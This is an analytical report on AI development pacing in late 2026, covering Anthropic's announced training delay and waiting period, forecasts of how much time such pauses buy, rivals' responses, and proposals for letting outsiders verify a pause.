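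Lifland expects much more from the waiting period, provided that Anthropic keeps it up while AI increasingly takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. The delay is about one waiting period for the earlier milestone and about two, or somewhat less, for the later one. This may be because researchers always work with slightly older AI, which puts them about one waiting period behind, and the older AI also makes slower progress on its successors, which delays them further.

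The estimates for the longer wait also rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's 14 days apply only to models that advance the frontier, so a company could largely avoid such a rule by making many improvements too small to count as advances. Nobody has yet been able to check such a forecast against experience.

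Amodei called six weeks "substantial", given how close his competitors are. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose six weeks of sales even if its research falls only a few days behind. A pause can therefore be expensive for the developer and still gain little time for safety.

Anthropic also meant to use a pause to make its models harder to steal. Suppose a theft would bring a rival's dangerous capabilities forward by four months, and better security lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The better security would then delay those capabilities by about 12 days on average, several times Lifland's figure. These numbers are invented, but they show why the work done during a pause may matter more than its length.

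Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed by the expense of the delay. This is weak evidence, though, because Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the shares that day. If the delay really was cheap, rivals can learn little from it about what Anthropic would do when stopping was expensive, because a company that cared less about safety could have afforded it too.

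An earlier decision is better evidence of resolve. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that this had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning does not show how large the loss has been.

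### What rivals did

The order of events rules out some explanations of how rivals behaved.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic | Amodei calls for a slower industry |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most capable models and halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| About 1 October | Google | Announces Gemini 4 Argon |
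| 26 October | Anthropic | Discloses a training delay in its prospectus |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | Google | Releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 22 November | OpenAI | Its chief scientist proposes shared safety thresholds |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announces the six-week delay and the 14-day wait |
| 30 November, hours later | OpenAI | Proposes limits on superintelligence |

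Google had the busiest autumn. Neon was its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* gives the order as Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Google claimed in its announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, that Neon ranked third on a widely used index of model ability.

Google's four releases are weak evidence that a rival raced ahead while Anthropic held back. Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched* confirms that Neon came out on Wednesday, 18 November, twelve days before Amodei's second essay. None of the four releases can have been a response to it. Neon did follow the prospectus by 23 days, but training and testing a large model takes much longer than that. Google could at most have hurried the final steps, and there is no evidence that it did. Google also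 limited Argon, the most powerful of the four, to a small number of organisations.

Google, by contrast, was free to respond to Amodei's first essay and to OpenAI's pause in September, and it kept releasing models after both. Anthropic did the same, releasing Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models in November. Calls for a slower pace did not stop either company from selling new products, but the releases don't show whether either changed the speed of its research, which is what the race models are about.

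OpenAI published its statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wanted to limit how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that it also asked other leading developers to commit to the same.

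The timing suggests that OpenAI was replying to Anthropic, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed common measures of progress and agreed safety thresholds on 22 November, at least a week earlier. Both companies had also been dealing with similar security failures since the summer, so they may have reached similar conclusions independently.

OpenAI offered common rules instead of matching Anthropic's pause with a new one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rival developers followed comparable standards. OpenAI argued that common standards would therefore help, since they would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. The offer is consistent with a company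 that wants to be careful as long as others are too, but a company that expected never to reach an agreement could make the same offer without giving anything up.

OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The figure depends on which text the developer uses and how it divides the text into pieces, so two companies can get different results from equally good models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges this problem and accepts that perplexity doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders cannot check them.

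In mid-September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that the industry did not need a common slowdown, and had pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was defending separate decisions by each company, which can prevent accidents that mainly hurt the company responsible but do not reassure a developer that is hurrying because it fears being overtaken.

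By the beginning of December, no rival had publicly matched Anthropic's delay or visibly taken advantage of it. A few days is too short a time to expect either. A rival exploiting the delay would expand its own training or start it sooner, and the public might not learn of that until months later, if at all.

Chinese developers are also rivals. Amodei estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, and he uses this as an argument against pausing. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly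 as they could without losing.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones and could steal only weaker models if American progress were slower. The usual race model assumes that a rival's speed does not depend on the leader's progress. But copying also helps a follower catch up while the leader waits. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If they kept improving at the same rate during a complete six-week halt, they would close about a third of that gap before a lack of new models to copy slowed them down.

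Amodei believes that Anthropic can also influence rivals by example. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and claims that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Altman's promise to admit evaluators fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence by staying at the front, and that even its best practices remain inadequate. Practices that help with recruitment are also the easiest for rivals to copy. A pause is harder to spread this way because a company that doesn't copy it may win customers from one that does.

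### Can outsiders check a pause?

A rival can respond to a pause only if it believes the pause is real. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The newsletter accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is even harder to observe, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and the same experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable.

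Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise about pace. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In his second essay he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September, had recommended similar steps.

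METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that development was 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, with a central estimate of about 2, and attributed around 80 per cent of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders could not have learned this from the company's public announcements. But before publication, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers, including rivals, therefore have to trust METR's judgement.

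Checking whether a large training run has started should be easier than measuring progress, because a run occupies many chips for a long time. An evaluator who can see how the company uses its computers could confirm that the run has not begun without revealing how capable the next AI model will be. This would help in the theoretical models of AI races where openness about capabilities makes rivals more reckless. It is harder for an evaluator to confirm that the company would otherwise have started the run in November. The company would need to register its plans with outsiders before changing them.

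The more dangerous the race, the less reliable the evaluator has to be. In the race game, if racing carries a 40 per cent chance of an accident, a rival matches a pause when it is more than 57 per cent sure the pause is real. If the chance is 30 per cent, it must be more than 93 per cent sure. Suppose the rival starts out thinking the pause is equally likely to be real or false. The evaluator always confirms a real pause, but a cheating company can fool him 20 per cent of the time. His confirmation then raises the rival's confidence to 83 per cent, so the rival matches the pause only in the more dangerous race. If a cheating company can fool him only 5 per cent of the time, confidence rises to 95 per cent, and the rival matches the pause in both races.

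The AI Futures Project has suggested rules designed to be easier to check. For example, a government could require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Auditors inside the companies would check the split. They would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that share. A company could still use the safety share to improve its models' abilities, but it would then be giving the improvements to its competitors.

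The group also proposes limiting companies to models at least nine months old for AI research. Auditors would have to recognise such research, which the group thinks they could learn with practice. A temporary ban on training would be simpler to enforce, since companies could use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies might still generate data for later training or make existing models more efficient.

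These proposals would need a law. Anthropic chose its evaluators and can decide how much they may publish, and it has not promised to continue its experiments. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, and wants the authorities to be able to block the training or use of dangerous models. Tech Trenches doubts how far Anthropic would go, noting that Politico reported in October on a much weaker draft bill that the company had been showing to Congress. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A company that broke its own 14-day rule would have fallen far short of that threshold.
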